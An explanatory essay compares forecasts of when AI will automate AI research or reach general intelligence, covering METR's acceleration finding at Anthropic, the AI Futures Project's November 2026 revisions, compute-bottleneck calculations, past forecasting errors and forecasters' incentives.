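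Anyone can join the forecasting site Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions. In late July 2026, the combined forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass several tests, including a conversation test and an old video game. The general AI milestone also requires a robot to assemble a model car.

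Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance at 60 percent or more that by the end of 2028 an AI could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. This was a personal judgement based on public information, from a post quoted by the AI vendor Apolo. OpenAI has set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but this is not an estimate of probability, since a company may announce a date that it has only a modest chance of meeting.

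Other forecasts extend a trend. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues reported tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, extended the same kind of trend in the scenario's *Timelines Forecast*. It used METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and added the condition that AI must work at least as quickly and cheaply as people. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised the group's dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using a wider set of methods.

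| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Hardware and software assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR pilot, August 2025 | Threefold acceleration for two years, before 2029 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% | Chip growth unlikely to speed up; improvements after the main training most likely to |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) | None stated with the target |
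| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if before 2100 | Any design, at up to five times the cost of human labour |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI able to build its successor without people | At least 60% by end of 2028 | Automation of research continues |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI, then general AI | August 2028, then October 2032 | Left to each forecaster |
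| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Months-long AI research projects automated | Mid-2028 (tentative) | Past trends continue |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, then AI able to do all white-collar work | Likely in 2027, then 35–65% before 2028 | Recent acceleration continues, with no substantial deliberate slowdown |

### Why the dates are not rivals

Some of the 22-year gap between Clark's date and the panel's is due to disagreement about AI, but much of it is due to the different events they describe. An AI could do all the work of an AI laboratory and still be worse than a good lawyer or therapist. Such an AI would meet Clark's description but not the panel's.

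Acceleration can also come before full automation, as it has at Anthropic, and full automation might not add much to it. In the pilot survey, experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

The groups disagree even more about what acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. For each event, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 percent and the experts' was above 18 percent. A gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration of AI. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split and expected physical barriers to slow its effects.

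Someone could therefore, without contradiction, put the chance of automated AI research by 2028 at 60 percent and the chance of a threefold acceleration at 20 percent, expect AGI in 2045, and doubt that a singularity will ever happen.

The panel's median date of 2050 also assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, a condition people often leave out. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance. Combining the two medians puts the chance by 2050 at about 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. Under the same assumption, experts gave a 25 percent chance by 2039, which is about 20 percent without it.

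Forecasts of what a panel will agree on can be misread. A prediction that 30 percent of panellists will choose an answer does not mean that the answer has a 30 percent chance of being right. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report after a critic, writing as titotal, explained that it had misdescribed the results of a question about panellists' future opinions.

### The revisions of November 2026

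METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled, mostly because of AI, moved several forecasts by years within a few days. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had expected a superhuman AI researcher in about 2030 and now expected one in 2027. He and his colleagues define this milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

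Their update compares several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in the share of research that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
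| Run the group's own model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These dates are close together partly because most of the methods use evidence from the same company, Anthropic. If its recent spurt was unusual, the dates will all be too early.

The February 2027 date also depends on a model that had not anticipated the new figure. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large acceleration by November. Lifland and colleagues kept the model and selected the few simulated futures that matched the new figure. If the model's structure is wrong, those futures are wrong too. The date is already later when the futures must also match an acceleration of only 1.2-fold in May. The group published quickly, warned of possible errors and could not say with confidence why the model had failed,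 though they thought their main conclusions would survive.

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these revisions but not their size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks forecasters should have revised their estimates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. His objection is partly fair, but an outside investigation is better evidence than a company's description of itself.

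The technologist Ramez Naam rejects the early dates. He argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real research is much messier than benchmark tasks, which a computer must be able to mark as right or wrong. He compared the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend implied.

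This is a serious problem for forecasts that equate a benchmark's task length with the same length of real work. It is less serious for the November revisions because they depend mainly on how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, since the company has not published comparable figures. But Anthropic's index also consists of easily checked tasks, so his objection partly applies to it too.

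METR's finding doesn't answer its 2025 survey question either. The survey question compares progress with 2018 to 2024, but according to Mowshowitz, the doubling is measured against March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already progressing faster. Anthropic may therefore be closer to a threefold acceleration than the doubling implies. To count as a threefold acceleration, the faster pace has to last long enough to produce six years' worth of growth in effective compute within two years.

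### How compute limits move the date

Forecasters who agree on how much AI helps researchers can still expect very different dates, depending on how much they think chips hold research back. Ajeya Cotra's response to METR's report shows where this enters the calculation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the observed doubling:

1. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses 2 to 3 times.
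2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and experimental compute has not accelerated, research labour must have grown by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. She arrives at about 10 times, and stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

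Her figure is close to the figure of 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, though their polls were weak evidence. If labour counted for only a third of the research effort, step 2 would require 8 to 27 times as much labour.

Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. To see how much compute limits matter to such a date, suppose that AI already gives researchers ten times as much effective labour, and that their effective labour doubles every six months (an invented figure). The table shows how long it takes until algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would without AI, if compute for experiments stays fixed and discoveries don't get harder.

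| View of compute for experiments | Labour needed | Time from now |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and compute matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 | 100 times | 20 months |
| The same elasticity, but labour counts for a third | 1,000 times | 40 months |
| Equal importance, elasticity 0.83 | About 810 times | 38 months |
| Equal importance, elasticity 0.67 | Impossible; the ceiling is 4 times the pace | Never |

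The same growth in AI labour therefore gives a forecast of mid-2028, early 2030 or no date at all. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. The doubling doesn't rule out a low ceiling. If algorithms could improve at most four times as fast, about six times the labour would still be enough to double their pace, but tripling it would take about 42 times the labour.

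Most forecasters don't expect faster hardware growth to make up for a slow software feedback loop. Both groups in the 2025 pilot thought it unlikely that growth in physical compute would accelerate much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, compared with 36 in 2024. That is only about 17 percent growth a year, although the figure includes ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, and newer chips do more work per watt.

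Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that Chan and colleagues, who warn of such an explosion, call it far from certain and list limited computing power and slow training runs among the things that could prevent it.

### Forecasts that progress overtook

Forecasts about narrower questions can already be checked, and most underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and himself with about 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while experts also underestimated it, but by less.

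| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
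| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026 |

Progress in task length nearly overtook the panel's year-end forecast while the survey was still open. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the survey closed on May 11. The result in mathematics is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which independent mathematicians have not yet formally validated.

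Todd blames his own errors mainly on uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He placed many of his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and others may have done the same.

This record is a good reason to distrust the most distant dates forecast for AI capabilities, but it doesn't show how much earlier those dates should be. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 and found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree mostly about what high benchmark scores imply for the rest of the world. Todd points out that forecasters were also right to expect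 little visible effect on economic growth and employment by 2026.

Panel experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their forecast of AI's impact by 2040 only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale. Level 8 stands for the technology of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 for the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture.

### Forecasters with something to sell

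Todd found that company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. Advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Claude was writing just over 80 percent of the code at Anthropic, where the share was probably much higher than at most companies.

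Forecasting an early singularity can help a company attract investors and staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR's assessment came out in the same month as Anthropic's planned share offering, possibly the largest ever. But METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. A company may want to hide its speed from competitors or regulators even while it advertises its products.

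Insiders also have information that the public lacks. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were still unreleased when METR examined them, so a forecaster who looked only at public products would have seen less of the acceleration. This inside knowledge makes Clark's 60 percent forecast worth taking seriously, even though his company benefits if people believe it. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on them for access and uses free computing they provide.

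Independent forecasters can have a stake too. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause, and a forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027 makes their case more urgent. Unlike the companies, they publish enough of their method for readers to see which assumption produces which date.

OpenAI's targets are harder to judge because the company both defined the research intern it had promised by September 2026 and judged that it had met the goal. The March 2028 target would be a better test if OpenAI agreed in advance on what the automated researcher must do and let an outside group decide whether it can.
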